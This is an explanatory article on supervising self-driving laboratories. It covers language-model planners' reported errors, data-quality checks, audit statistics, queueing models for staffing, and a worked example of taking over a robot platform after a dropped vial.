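Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, compared human and AI planners at the University of Liverpool. The planners looked for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen under light, using up to ten of 25 available ingredients. After some shared early batches, a team of chemists and two runs of a language model were each allowed 160 experiments, in ten batches of 16.

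The researchers then made each planner's best mixture 15 times. The chemists' mixture produced an average of 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, compared with 117 and 103 for the model's two mixtures. The chemists spent about 35 hours thinking and the model about one hour, so its results were respectable for the time it took. But its reasoning contained errors, and Möller and colleagues point out that people found them only by inspecting that reasoning.

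| When | The model's error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1 | Treated the full weight of a platinum salt as platinum, which makes up less than half of it | It set the platinum too low in every sample |
| Batch 13 | Proposed the same 16 experiments as in batch 12 | A batch repeated by mistake |
| Batch 15 | Described the results as insensitive to small changes in a surfactant, when halving the amount had cut output by almost half | It did not correct this until batch 19 |
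| Batch 29 | Confused the best mixture from earlier 60-minute tests with the best for the current 15-minute tests | All the remaining batches were affected |

After the last of these errors, the researchers restarted the model from the end of batch 29 with a new prompt. It confused the two mixtures again in two of the four remaining batches. The platinum error also recurred in most of the repeat starts in which the model attempted the calculation. Running a planner twice and comparing its answers is therefore a weak check, because the planner can make the same mistake both times.

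The model also lacked information that would have revealed a measurement problem. At high hydrogen levels the gas detector became saturated, and its signal split into two peaks. A person could see this on the chart, but the software gave the model only the area under the peak. After 20 batches with 60 minutes of light exposure, the researchers shortened the exposure to 15 minutes to keep the readings within range.

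Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a simpler error in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign. Given access to new reagents, GPT-5 put so many into a recipe that it set the amount of water below zero. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. This practical fix could have created a new silent error. If a 20-microlitre recipe calls for minus 2 microlitres of water, the well ends up with 22 microlitres and every ingredient is about 9% more dilute than planned, so someone also has to correct the recorded concentrations.

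Ordinary software could catch several of these mistakes. It can reject negative volumes, compare each batch with earlier ones, and look up the best result under the current conditions so the planner does not have to remember it. Catching the platinum error required someone to check the chemistry.

Other AI agents can help with the checking. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a lead agent that worked with other agents and people. The lead agent caught 88 of its 190 recorded errors itself, other agents caught 75 and people caught 27. These figures cover only errors that were caught, so they don't indicate how many were missed.

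The hardest errors to catch are those that still produce a complete and plausible result. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) reports both these silent errors and more obvious ones in simulations run by AI agents. In a task on how lithium ions move, all five runs of the basic version contained silent errors. In a copper-deposition task, stronger models made two errors, but both would have crashed the simulation and so been noticed.

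A supervisor should also check whether the planner uses the results at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave open-source language models randomly shuffled results instead of the real ones while the models chose genes and molecules to test. The models performed just as well, which suggests they were relying on what they already knew. A laboratory can run the same test offline on its own past data. If shuffling the results makes no difference to the quality of the planner's choices, the laboratory is paying for measurements that the planner ignores.

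*AlphaLab* (2026), which describes AI agents doing computing research, suggests a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments. This interval is based on its developers' experience, not on a comparison of different intervals. It would have suited the Liverpool campaign, since a chemist could have reviewed each batch of 16 before the robot started it.

### Checks to build into every batch

Each batch should include a control, which is a recipe whose result the laboratory already knows, made by the robot in the same way as the others. A blank, with a key ingredient left out, can reveal contamination. The laboratory should also measure a sealed reference sample if it has one that stays stable. If the instrument measures the reference correctly but the robot-made control gives the wrong result, the fault is probably in the ingredients or the dispensing, not the instrument. Controls should change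 position from batch to batch, or a fault in one corner of the plate could go unnoticed for months.

**Drift charts.** A control can pass every time while its readings slowly move away from the expected value. To see this, staff plot each reading as *z*, its distance from the expected value in standard deviations. An alarm at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 370 batches, but takes an average of 44 batches to detect a sensor that has shifted by one standard deviation. A cumulative sum is much quicker:

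*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

If the control reads one standard deviation too high every time, *S* grows by half a point per batch. A chart that raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5, and keeps a second sum for downward drift, detects the same shift in about 10 batches on average and gives a false alarm about once in 465 batches.

**Blind replicates.** The platform should repeat some earlier recipes under new labels, in different positions and in a later batch. Copies on the same plate share its faults, and a planner that can recognise a repeat may explain away any difference in the results. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 3 points, two sound measurements of the same recipe will differ by more than about 8 points only 5% of the time. Many replicates should repeat recipes that gave poor results, because the planner is unlikely to return to those. In the seven-recipe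 example, one repeat of recipe 6 would have given 80% instead of the recorded 20%.

**Mass and volume balances.** The liquid that leaves the supply bottles should equal the liquid that reaches the samples and the waste, apart from evaporation. The Liverpool platform weighed what it dispensed, and Yeow and colleagues compared those amounts with the recipes across 912 experiments. Only 13 of 4,526 liquid dispenses were wrong by 0.25 millilitres or more, the smallest step between recipes. Powder dispensing was far less reliable, and 40 of 143 dispenses were wrong by 0.2 milligrams or more, the smallest step for powders. The planner received both the intended and actual amounts, so it could account for the errors.

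Weighing is less informative for small wells. A missed dispense of 200 microlitres of water changes a plate's weight by 0.2 grams, which is easy to detect, but weighing the whole plate cannot identify which well is short. A missed dispense of 5 microlitres changes the weight by only 0.005 grams, which evaporation can hide. A balance also cannot distinguish two liquids of similar density.

**Quarantine.** When a control fails, every result since the last control that passed is suspect. The software should keep those results but withhold them from the planner until someone has investigated. The laboratory should set this rule in advance and apply it to welcome and unwelcome results alike, or people will be tempted to keep the results they like.

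Experiments that the planner chose because of bad data can still produce sound measurements. In the seven-recipe example, the results for recipes 1, 3 and 4 were correct. If the laboratory removes only the false 20% and refits the model, the planner's next choice is recipe 6, the best one.

### Random audits by a person

Controls and replicates can miss errors in the analysis or the planning, so a person should also audit some runs from start to finish. The software picks the runs at random. The auditor looks at the planner's reasons, the amounts dispensed, any camera images and the raw signal, and works out the result before seeing the recorded value.

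In the flow-chemistry campaign run by Möller and colleagues' agent, the first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as valid. The raw signal mattered because the zero could have meant either that no product had formed or that the software had missed the product's signal. At the operator's request, the agent examined the full spectrum. It found a strong signal elsewhere but only background where the product's signal should have been, so the zero was probably real.

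Random audits need large numbers to find rare failures. If a share *p* of runs fail silently and every audit of a failed run detects the failure, the chance that *n* independent audits find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 2%, the laboratory needs 149 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The probability that n audits find no failures is 0.98ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.98 gives 148.3, which rounds up to 149.

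| Share of runs that fail silently | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

At a 2% failure rate, a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure takes 149 audits if they detect every failure they examine, and 186 if they detect only 80%. A small campaign needs fewer because each audit leaves fewer runs to check. With three failures among 160 runs, 101 audits are enough if they detect every failure they examine, though that is still most of the campaign.

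At ten minutes each, 149 audits take about 25 hours. A laboratory that did five a day would need a month, and the planner might use hundreds of bad results in that time. Audits are therefore too slow to protect a single campaign from rare faults, so the laboratory has to rely on controls and replicates for that. Audits are much better for finding an error that affects a large share of the results, as at the A-Lab. Over several months, the laboratory can also use them to estimate how many failures its other checks miss.

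Staff should separately examine any result that would change the direction of the search or appear in a publication. Those results are not a random sample, so staff should leave them out when estimating the failure rate.

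## How many laboratories one person can look after

The number of platforms one person can cover depends on how often each one needs help and how long the help takes, because someone repairing one platform cannot help with another at the same time. Few laboratories publish both figures, but any laboratory can log them.

### What to log

The log should record how long each platform runs between interventions and how long each intervention occupies the person. The second figure includes time spent travelling, working out what the platform has been doing, making the repair and checking that the run has restarted properly. A log of hands-on time alone would record only ten minutes for a ten-minute repair that required a 45-minute drive.

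For each intervention, staff can record when the platform stopped, when someone learned of it, when that person started work, when the platform was running again and when the person was free. They should also record the cause, and list planned visits such as refills separately. If faults occur at random, about 100 are enough to estimate the average time between faults to within roughly 20%.

Published figures tend to describe the best run. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes reporting the longest time an experiment ran without human input and the number of commands the instruments completed without it. Its best results, on a colour-mixing task, were 8 hours 12 minutes and 387 commands. A platform that needed help every 2.7 hours on average would run that long without help about once in 20 attempts, so a record like this is little help in deciding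 how many people to put on a rota.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, usually measured as time. If a platform runs for an average time *R* between interventions and each intervention takes an average time *S*, then:

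fan-out = (*R* + *S*)/*S* = *R*/*S* + 1

If each platform needs help every six hours on average and each repair takes 20 minutes, including getting there and understanding the fault, the fan-out is 360/20 + 1 = 19. After repairing one platform, the person has six hours before it needs help again, which is just enough time to repair the other 18. With 19 platforms, the person therefore never stops working, and some platforms must wait for repair unless the faults arrive in perfect rotation.

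Olsen and Goodrich offer the formula as a guide for designers and point out several weaknesses. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without improving the robot, so a laboratory should also count faults per experiment. Interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out its situation. They think this second task, which they call context acquisition, is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. It is harder when the robots differ, so ten identical platforms should be easier to supervise than ten different ones.

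Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* restates the formula using activity time, which includes useful work a robot does while a person attends to it. This measure suits a platform that keeps running while someone refills a bottle.

Later researchers added the time robots spend waiting. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising several drones and included delays from queues and from lost awareness, when the operator has not noticed that a drone needs help. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. Even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases, it fell by 36%. In a simple version of their approach, the average waiting time *W* joins the repair time:

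fan-out = *R*/(*S* + *W*) + 1

An average wait of 15 minutes lowers the estimate for the example from 19 platforms to about 11, but the wait depends on how many platforms there are.

### The repair queue

The machine-repair queue is the standard model in operations research for one mechanic who looks after several machines. It assumes that faults are independent, that the mechanic takes them in order of arrival, and that running times and repair times both follow exponential distributions. Under an exponential distribution, short times are common and a few are very long, and a platform that has run all day is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just restarted.

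For *N* platforms, let *r* = *S*/*R*, which is 20/360 or 1/18 in the example. The probability that the person is free is:

*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *k*)!] *r*ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *N*

Here *k* is the number of platforms that are stopped. The share of time the person is busy is *B* = 1 − *P*₀, and the average wait before a repair begins is:

*W* = *NS*/*B* − *R* − *S*

For ten platforms, the sum begins 1 + 10/18 + (10 × 9)/18² and comes to about 2.03. The person is free 1/2.03, or 49%, of the time and busy the other 51%. The average wait is (10 × 20)/0.5065 − 360 − 20, or about 15 minutes.

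| Platforms | Time the person is busy | Average wait before repair | Faults that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 51% | 15 minutes | 7% |
| 15 | 73% | 33 minutes | 21% |
| 19 | 86% | 60 minutes | 40% |

Fan-out estimates workload almost correctly. With a fan-out limit of 19 platforms, looking after ten would keep one person busy 53% of the time, close to the queueing model's 51%. But fan-out leaves out the time platforms spend waiting when faults overlap. With 19 platforms, only about 15.5 are running on average, because the rest are waiting or under repair. Going from 15 platforms to 19 adds only about 2.5 running platforms.

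Ten platforms produce about 12 faults in an eight-hour shift, and repairing them takes one person four hours. The other four hours are not free, because they have to cover restocking, control samples, audits, paperwork and lunch.

Small reductions in repair time can shorten waits considerably. If better fault messages cut the average repair from 20 minutes to 15, the average wait at ten platforms would fall by about half, to 8 minutes.

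*Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with remote operators of automated vehicles, who helped stopped vehicles get past road works. As the number of requests increased, each one waited longer on average for an operator. Of the control methods tested, planning a path for the vehicle led to the shortest waits. Laboratory staff have different tasks, but they too can handle only one request at a time.

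### Short deadlines and shared causes

A laboratory should choose the number of platforms per person by the share of faults that miss their repair deadline, rather than by the average wait. With ten platforms, the average wait would be 15 minutes, but if samples last an hour, 18% of faults would take longer than that from the stop to the end of the repair, compared with 5% with one platform. The average is low because more than half of the faults do not wait at all.

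Handling urgent alarms first helps, though someone halfway through replacing a pump may not be able to leave it. If a late response would endanger people, no staffing level is good enough, and the equipment has to reach a safe state automatically.

The queue calculation also depends on faults being independent. If a network failure stops all ten platforms and each needs its own 20-minute repair, the average wait is 90 minutes and the last platform waits three hours. Software that restarts all the platforms together once the network returns would help more than assigning fewer platforms to each person. The laboratory could also arrange for a second person to come in when several platforms stop at once.

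### Staffing in real laboratories

*Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) describes running a self-driving laboratory called ScatterLab at MAX IV, a Swedish facility that produces intense X-rays. ScatterLab made gold nanoparticles, measured how they scattered the X-rays and chose the next recipe from the results. Five people, three of whom had never worked at such a facility, monitored it during the four days of X-ray time. An operator watched the incoming data and camera feeds continuously.

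Five people for one platform is about the number needed to staff one position continuously. Four days contain twelve eight-hour shifts, or two to three per person. A permanent position needs a similar number, because a week has 168 hours and each person might work 40 of them, less holidays and illness.

The operators did not need to be specialists. Most errors paused the system, and someone restarted it from the last successful step. Pumps sometimes failed to respond after a brief loss of Wi-Fi, bubbles entered the measuring tube, and samples missed the X-ray beam. The mixing module failed after experiment 26, and deposits built up in the cell where lamps lit the samples.

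The shortest deadline was for bubbles. When one spoiled a measurement, the operator had ten seconds to mark the measurement as failed so that the planner would not use it. If the operator had also been looking after a second platform, at the fault rates in the example, they would have been busy with that platform about 5% of the time when a bubble appeared. With ten platforms, the figure would be 46%.

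An automated check could remove the need to watch for bubbles. ScatterLab already detected the arrival of liquid by comparing one-second X-ray readings with the pattern for air, and a similar check during the measurement might catch many bubbles. The software could also set doubtful results aside.

Continuous cover made more sense for ScatterLab than for most laboratories, because X-ray time was scarce. The campaign's 56 experiments, at an average of 17 minutes each, took about 16 of the 96 hours. Installation, repeat measurements and failed experiments also had to fit into the four days, so any idle hour left less time for experiments.

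The cost figures from Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign show why laboratories should measure staff time. The team calculates that the campaign run by its language-model agent cost €203, 13% less than the €233 for a human-directed campaign. Neither figure includes operator time, because nobody measured it. With a difference of only €30, an extra hour of a chemist's time in either campaign could change the comparison.

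The operator sent the agent 69 messages during the campaign, or about one for every half-hour the platform was in use. This count is a poor measure of how often the operator had to intervene, because some messages dealt with a stopped run while others asked for a plot or an explanation. In one stretch of four experiments, the campaign stopped at least three times. Two stops followed NMR results that failed a quality check, and one occurred when the optimisation software took too long to respond. By recording the causes of stops, a laboratory can see which interventions to automate first. The operator in this campaign later approved automatic retries for failed quality checks.

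### On site, remote or on call

The calculation for ten platforms assumes that someone is awake and nearby. Other staffing arrangements change how long an intervention takes and what the person can do.

| Cover | Usual delay before someone acts | What they can fix | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site | Minutes, unless they are busy | Most faults | Repairs that overlap |
| Remote and awake | Minutes, unless they are busy | Software faults, doubtful data and some robot errors | Refills, leaks and broken parts |
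| On call from home at night | About an hour | Most faults, after travelling | Sleep |

For someone who lives 45 minutes away, a 20-minute repair takes 110 minutes including the drive both ways. This reduces the fan-out in the example from 19 platforms to about four. Even one would be too many for most people, because a platform that needs help every six hours on average would wake its supervisor on 74% of eight-hour nights.

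To leave nine nights in ten undisturbed, the platforms together must average at least 76 hours between calls. With ten platforms, each would have to average about 760 hours, or a month, between calls. Few laboratories will manage that, so most would do better to call someone at night only for faults that will ruin samples or equipment, and leave other stopped platforms until morning.

A laboratory can weigh the platform time lost by waiting until morning against the cost of a night shift. If nobody restarts it, a platform from the example runs for an average of 4.4 hours of an eight-hour night. Ten of them would provide 44 platform-hours, compared with about 73 if someone were on site, so the night shift would gain 29 platform-hours for eight hours of work. With only one platform it would gain about three, which would be worthwhile only if platform time were very valuable, as it was for ScatterLab.

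Remote cover can make on-call work more bearable. If a remote operator resolves two-thirds of the faults and the rest need a visit, each of the ten platforms could have a fault about every 250 hours, or roughly every ten days, and the person on call would still sleep through nine nights in ten. The operator could work from another time zone, during the day there. Controlling a robot arm remotely need not take long. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which novices' successful attempts at a camera-aiming task took 39 to 77 seconds on average, depending on the guidance they received. Diagnosing a real fault would probably take longer.

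A new laboratory has no log to put into these formulas. It can begin with two or three platforms per person and add one at a time, checking after each addition how many faults were not handled in time and how often someone had to get up at night.

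## Taking over after a fault and restarting the run

A person who answers a fault call has to bring the platform back to a state in which the software's record matches the equipment. The safest order is:

1. Make the platform safe.
2. Establish where everything is and what condition it is in.
3. Diagnose the fault.
4. Repair it.
5. Decide which samples and data to keep.
6. Certify that the software's record matches the equipment.
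7. Restart.

A restart button beside the error message makes it tempting to restart the run without completing the earlier steps. Skipping them may be harmless after a brief loss of Wi-Fi, but it is dangerous if there is broken glass under the robot.

### A vial dropped at 2:10 a.m.

Suppose a robot arm is working with eight capped glass vials, each holding 5 millilitres of a reaction mixture in ethanol. Each vial is heated at 70 °C for 60 minutes, and then the arm moves it to a cold rack to stop the reaction. The arm loaded the vials into the heating block four minutes apart, so they are due out at the same intervals.

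The arm moves vials 1 to 4 on time. At 2:10 a.m. it drops vial 5 on the way to the rack. A sensor detects that the gripper is empty, the local controller stops the arm and switches off the heater, and the alarm system starts calling people. The first person doesn't answer. The deputy lives 45 minutes away and reaches the bench at 3:25.

Vials 6, 7 and 8 are still in the block. They had been heating for 56, 52 and 48 minutes when the arm stopped, and their contents have kept reacting as the block cooled.

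### What to show the person who arrives

The call only had to help the deputy decide whether to make the trip, but at the bench they need enough detail to act without reading through the log.

| Information | In the example |
|---|---|
| What stopped | The arm, at 2:10, while carrying vial 5 from the heating block to the cold rack |
| Hazards | Possible broken glass and spilled ethanol; heater off, block at 28 °C; gripper's compressed air still on |
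| Sample positions and ages | Vials 1–4 in the cold rack since 1:54, 1:58, 2:02 and 2:06; vials 6–8 in the block since 1:14, 1:18 and 1:22 |
| Deadlines | Vials 6–8 were due out at 2:14, 2:18 and 2:22; vials 1–4 need measuring by 8:00 |
| Recent actions | The last ten commands, with times and results |
| Attempted remedies | The software closed the gripper once more, found nothing and stopped |
| Uncertain facts | Where vial 5 is, whether it broke and whether it hit another vial |

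The uncertain facts need as much prominence as the rest. In this example, the software's record places vial 5 in the gripper because the last successful command was to pick it up, but the sensor indicates that the gripper is empty. If the deputy saw only the record, they would look for the vial in the wrong place. Every reading also needs a timestamp, since a block temperature of 28 °C may be out of date if the thermometer stopped reporting an hour ago.

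RoBridge, the program that guards the flow-chemistry robot described in earlier sections, includes some of this information in every status report. Möller and colleagues designed the reports to show who must act next (the robot, a technician or the agent), how long the situation has lasted, how long it usually lasts and the most useful next action. A laboratory would still need to add its samples' ages and deadlines.

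### Why people who step in are slow to understand

A full display matters because people who have not been running a process understand it less well when they take over. Endsley and Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. The experiment used five levels of control: participants decided unaided, the program recommended an option, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they objected, or it decided everything. The program then failed and participants had to decide for themselves.

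Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Participants who had relied on the automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less about what those facts meant for the journey. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because participants were passively receiving information instead of actively working through it.

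This suggests that a laboratory display should show what the readings mean as well as the readings themselves. "Vial 6 has been in the block for 71 minutes longer than planned" is more useful to someone who has not been following the run than a start time and a temperature curve.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, applied the idea to process control. One of their examples is a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the engine problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A laboratory's temperature controller can similarly hide a failing heater by raising the power to keep the block at 70 °C. The arrival display should therefore show each controller's output before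 the stop, as well as whether it was holding its target.

Kaber and Endsley also compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer, in an experiment where 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. In a 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Kaber and Endsley reported that this help improved performance only while the automation worked. When it failed, students who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

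These results come from short tasks on a screen, and a 2012 paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, noted that few studies had examined the effect of the degree of automation systematically and that their results were somewhat mixed. The deputy in the example also differs from the participants in both experiments. They had at least been watching, while the deputy was asleep and has everything to learn. The stopped platform at least gives the deputy time to read the display. (Losing skills over months without practice is a separate problem.)

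### Seconds in a car and an hour in a laboratory

Researchers have timed takeovers far more often in cars than anywhere else. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. The average was just under three seconds. Several conditions went with slower or faster takeovers:

| Condition | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| More urgent situation | Shorter |
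| Sound or vibration in the warning, compared with a visual warning or none | Shorter |
| Earlier takeover in the same experiment | Shorter |
| Phone or other device in the driver's hand | Longer |
| Task that takes the driver's eyes off the road | Longer |

Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. The effect of urgency is hard to interpret, because a driver with more time may choose to use it.

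These times mostly run from the warning to the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or braking. Understanding the situation can take longer. In another driving experiment, 34 people watched clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene. Their knowledge of how many cars were present kept improving until the clips were about 7 to 12 seconds long.

A laboratory cannot use these figures to predict how quickly its staff will respond. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road, with working controls and a familiar task, whereas the deputy has to wake up, answer, travel, get into the building and put on protective equipment before seeing the platform. Taking three seconds longer to react to the phone would make little difference to a 75-minute response.

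Some of these patterns may still apply in laboratories. An audible call should work better than a light on a screen, and the response to a first real callout will probably be slower than the response to a second. If slower responses are also more variable, a laboratory should base its deadlines on its slowest ordinary callouts rather than the average. For example, if the average response takes 75 minutes but one in ten takes more than two hours, samples that last 90 minutes would be lost on at least one callout in ten.

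### Making the workspace safe to enter

A stopped robot may start again while someone is reaching past it. The arm could be waiting for a sensor, a remote operator could send a command, or the software could clear the fault and resume. RoBridge restarts a campaign automatically after many temporary faults, which is useful overnight but risky when somebody is at the machine. For example, a technician who pushes a loose cable back in may restore the connection the software needs to restart.

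Industrial robots have killed people who entered their workspace. In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to retrieve parts. Laboratory arms are usually much smaller, and many stop when they meet resistance. This limits the force of a collision but does little to protect someone from a broken vial, a needle or a hot liquid in the gripper.

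RoBridge has a maintenance hold for when someone opens the enclosure. The hold blocks new work without cancelling existing runs, and releasing it returns the platform to its previous state. Möller and colleagues made the hold harmless to experiments so that people would use it freely. However, applying it requires an operator's login, and a technician's is not enough. A laboratory with the same arrangement has to give its night staff operator access so that they can apply the hold when needed.

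A software hold does not replace energy isolation, which means physically disconnecting equipment from whatever could move, heat or pressurise it. An emergency stop is quick, but another person can release it. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires a procedure called lockout for much maintenance work. A worker shuts the machine down, disconnects its energy sources, and attaches a personal lock so nobody else can reconnect them. The worker then releases any stored energy and tries to start the machine to confirm that it is isolated. For equipment powered only through a plug, unplugging it is enough if the person doing the work keeps control of the plug.

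Stored energy is easy to overlook on a laboratory platform. After the power goes off, compressed air can still close a gripper, a raised axis can drop, and a centrifuge can keep spinning. A mobile robot has its own battery, so it stays powered when the bench is isolated. Removing energy can also create hazards, because some grippers open when they lose air. The person taking over should check what a gripper is holding before venting its air.

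In the example, the gripper is empty. The deputy switches off the arm and heating block at sockets outside the enclosure, then closes and vents the gripper's air supply. The deputy leaves the cold rack and the fume extraction on. The extraction must keep running because five millilitres of ethanol produces about two litres of vapour, enough to bring roughly 60 litres of still air to the lowest concentration that can burn. Since nobody else is in the building, the deputy phones a colleague before reaching in and again after finishing.

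Laboratories where people and mobile robots share equipment also need rules for ordinary access. The University of Liverpool's *Human, please may I use the fume hood when you're finished?* describes a robot that uses AI to predict whether someone is waiting for an instrument or using it. These predictions may help a robot take turns, but they are not reliable enough to protect a person with an arm inside an enclosure.

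### Finding and repairing the fault

Before moving anything, the deputy should photograph the workspace and save the logs. The position of the fallen vial may show whether it slipped early or caught on the rack, and tidying up destroys that evidence. The deputy should also leave the arm where it is, because some systems send the arm to a home position when they restart, and the path may now be blocked.

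Suppose the deputy finds vial 5 cracked beside the block and a worn rubber pad on the gripper. The worn pad could have caused the drop, but so could low air pressure, a badly fitted cap or a rack that has shifted. After replacing the pad, the deputy can stand clear and test the repair by having the arm repeat the transfer with sealed vials of water. If the fault still made the arm drop one vial in ten, the arm would complete 20 transfers without a drop 12% of the time, but 30 transfers only 4% of the time. At half a minute each, 30 transfers take 15 minutes.

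Low air pressure would have wider consequences than a worn pad, because the same air might operate the valves that dispense liquids. The deputy should therefore be reasonably certain what caused the drop before deciding which earlier results the laboratory can trust.

### Repairs by remote control

An operator can occasionally fix a fault remotely by steering the robot arm from a screen. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small six-jointed arm that had a camera on its wrist. The operator controlled it with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, lifted, tilted and twisted. Six men with little experience of remote control each dealt with three simulated faults, making 86 attempts between them.

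| Fault | What the operator had to do | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted transfer | Move a vial from one holder to another | 28 |
| Missing equipment | Find a vial holder and put it in the right place | 30 |
| Dropped vial | Tilt the arm, pick up the fallen vial and put it in its holder | 28 |

Wu and colleagues compared two sets of controls. In one, the knob controlled all six directions of movement and rotation. In the other, two of the rotations had separate keys, so pushing the knob could not tilt the gripper by accident. Participants completed the tasks an average of 25.6 seconds faster with the separated controls (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 36.6 seconds). The *p*-value was 0.031, the lowest possible for their test with six participants, which means that every participant was faster on average with the separated controls.

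The times include only successful attempts. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, overextended, left its permitted area or stopped because it met too much force. The average success rate was 70.5% with the combined controls and 80.4% with the separated ones. Chance could explain that difference, since there were only about 43 attempts with each set of controls.

For a laboratory, the failure rate matters more than the time taken, because a failed move could drop a second vial on the floor. If someone had been available to move vials 6, 7 and 8 remotely, they would have faced a task like the interrupted transfer, in which 71% of attempts succeeded with the combined controls and 86% with the separated ones. If each move succeeded independently at those rates, the operator would complete all three 36% of the time with the combined controls and 64% with the separated ones.

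Practice should improve those odds. In a second experiment, eight people steered the arm's camera around obstacles until a marker on the screen lined up with one on the bench. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded in the first two rounds, but everyone succeeded in the sixth. The researchers then demonstrated two routes and asked participants to copy them in six more rounds. One was the shortest practical route, at 375 millimetres. The other was 755 millimetres long but broke the movement into simpler stages and began by lifting the arm clear of a vial holder.

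Successful attempts took roughly half as long after the demonstrations as before them. Guidance may have helped, but everyone had already practised six times before receiving any, so the experiment can't separate the effect of guidance from that of practice. Giving half the participants guidance from the start would have made the comparison fairer. When participants copied the longer route, their paths averaged 373 millimetres, half its length, so a laboratory cannot assume that operators will keep to a demonstrated path round fragile equipment.

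Neither experiment called people away from other work. Participants came to operate the robot and knew their task, so the study measured how long a repair takes once someone is ready to start. A person woken at home may reach the controls within a few minutes, while still groggy, whereas the deputy has a 45-minute journey in which to wake up.

Wu and colleagues also demonstrated other remote tasks, including cleaning up a simulated spill, throwing away sharp waste and wiping a whiteboard. They present these as illustrations and did not measure them. A button on their system returns the arm to a neutral position but does not guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions on the way, so the operator has to make sure the path is clear. A camera on the wrist may not show the whole path, so anyone working remotely needs a second, fixed camera and confirmation that nobody is at the bench.

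### Which samples and data to keep

Once the platform is safe, the deputy has to decide what to do with the eight vials. Vial 5 is lost, so the software should record its result as missing, not as a yield of zero. Vials 1 to 4 came out on time, so they can go on to measurement if their caps are intact, their labels match the record and they can still meet the 8:00 deadline.

Vials 6 to 8 are harder. They spent 75 minutes in a cooling block after the arm stopped, but a reaction slows as it cools. As a rough guide, many reactions run about half as fast for each 10 °C drop in temperature. The extra heating is then equivalent to this many minutes at 70 °C:

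∫ 2^((*T*(*t*) − 70)/10) d*t*

Here *T*(*t*) is the block's temperature *t* minutes after the heater went off. If the block cools towards a room temperature of 20 °C and loses 63% of the remaining difference every 40 minutes, the extra heating over 75 minutes is equivalent to about 16 minutes at full temperature. If the reaction rate falls to a third for each 10 °C drop, the equivalent is about 9 minutes.

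| Vial | Minutes at 70 °C before the stop | Equivalent total if the rate halves | Equivalent total if the rate falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56 | 72 | 65 |
| 7 | 52 | 68 | 61 |
| 8 | 48 | 64 | 57 |

Suppose the laboratory accepts heating times within 10% of the planned 60 minutes, or 54 to 66. Vial 8 qualifies under both assumptions, while vials 6 and 7 qualify only if the reaction slows sharply. The deputy could send vial 8 for measurement with a note of its temperature history and repeat the other two recipes later. Measuring vials 6 and 7 might still be useful to a chemist, but the planner shouldn't receive the results as if the vials had followed the recipe.

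The laboratory should set the 10% rule before anyone sees the yields. It also needs a saved temperature record from the block, because without one nobody can make this calculation and all three vials have to be discarded.

### Why someone has to certify the layout

The software's record may now be wrong in several places. It may still list vial 5 in the gripper, and the software cannot detect that the deputy moved three vials by hand. If the software resumes from the last successful step, the arm may try to put down a vial it is not holding. The instrument could then measure an empty position and report a yield of zero.

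Errors in the supplies can last much longer. Suppose the deputy knocks over a bottle of stock solution while clearing the glass, leaving 6 of its 10 millilitres. If each experiment uses half a millilitre, the record shows enough for 20 more experiments, but the bottle holds enough for only 12. The last eight will run short, possibly without an error message. Swapping two bottles is worse, because every later experiment will contain the wrong ingredient in a normal volume.

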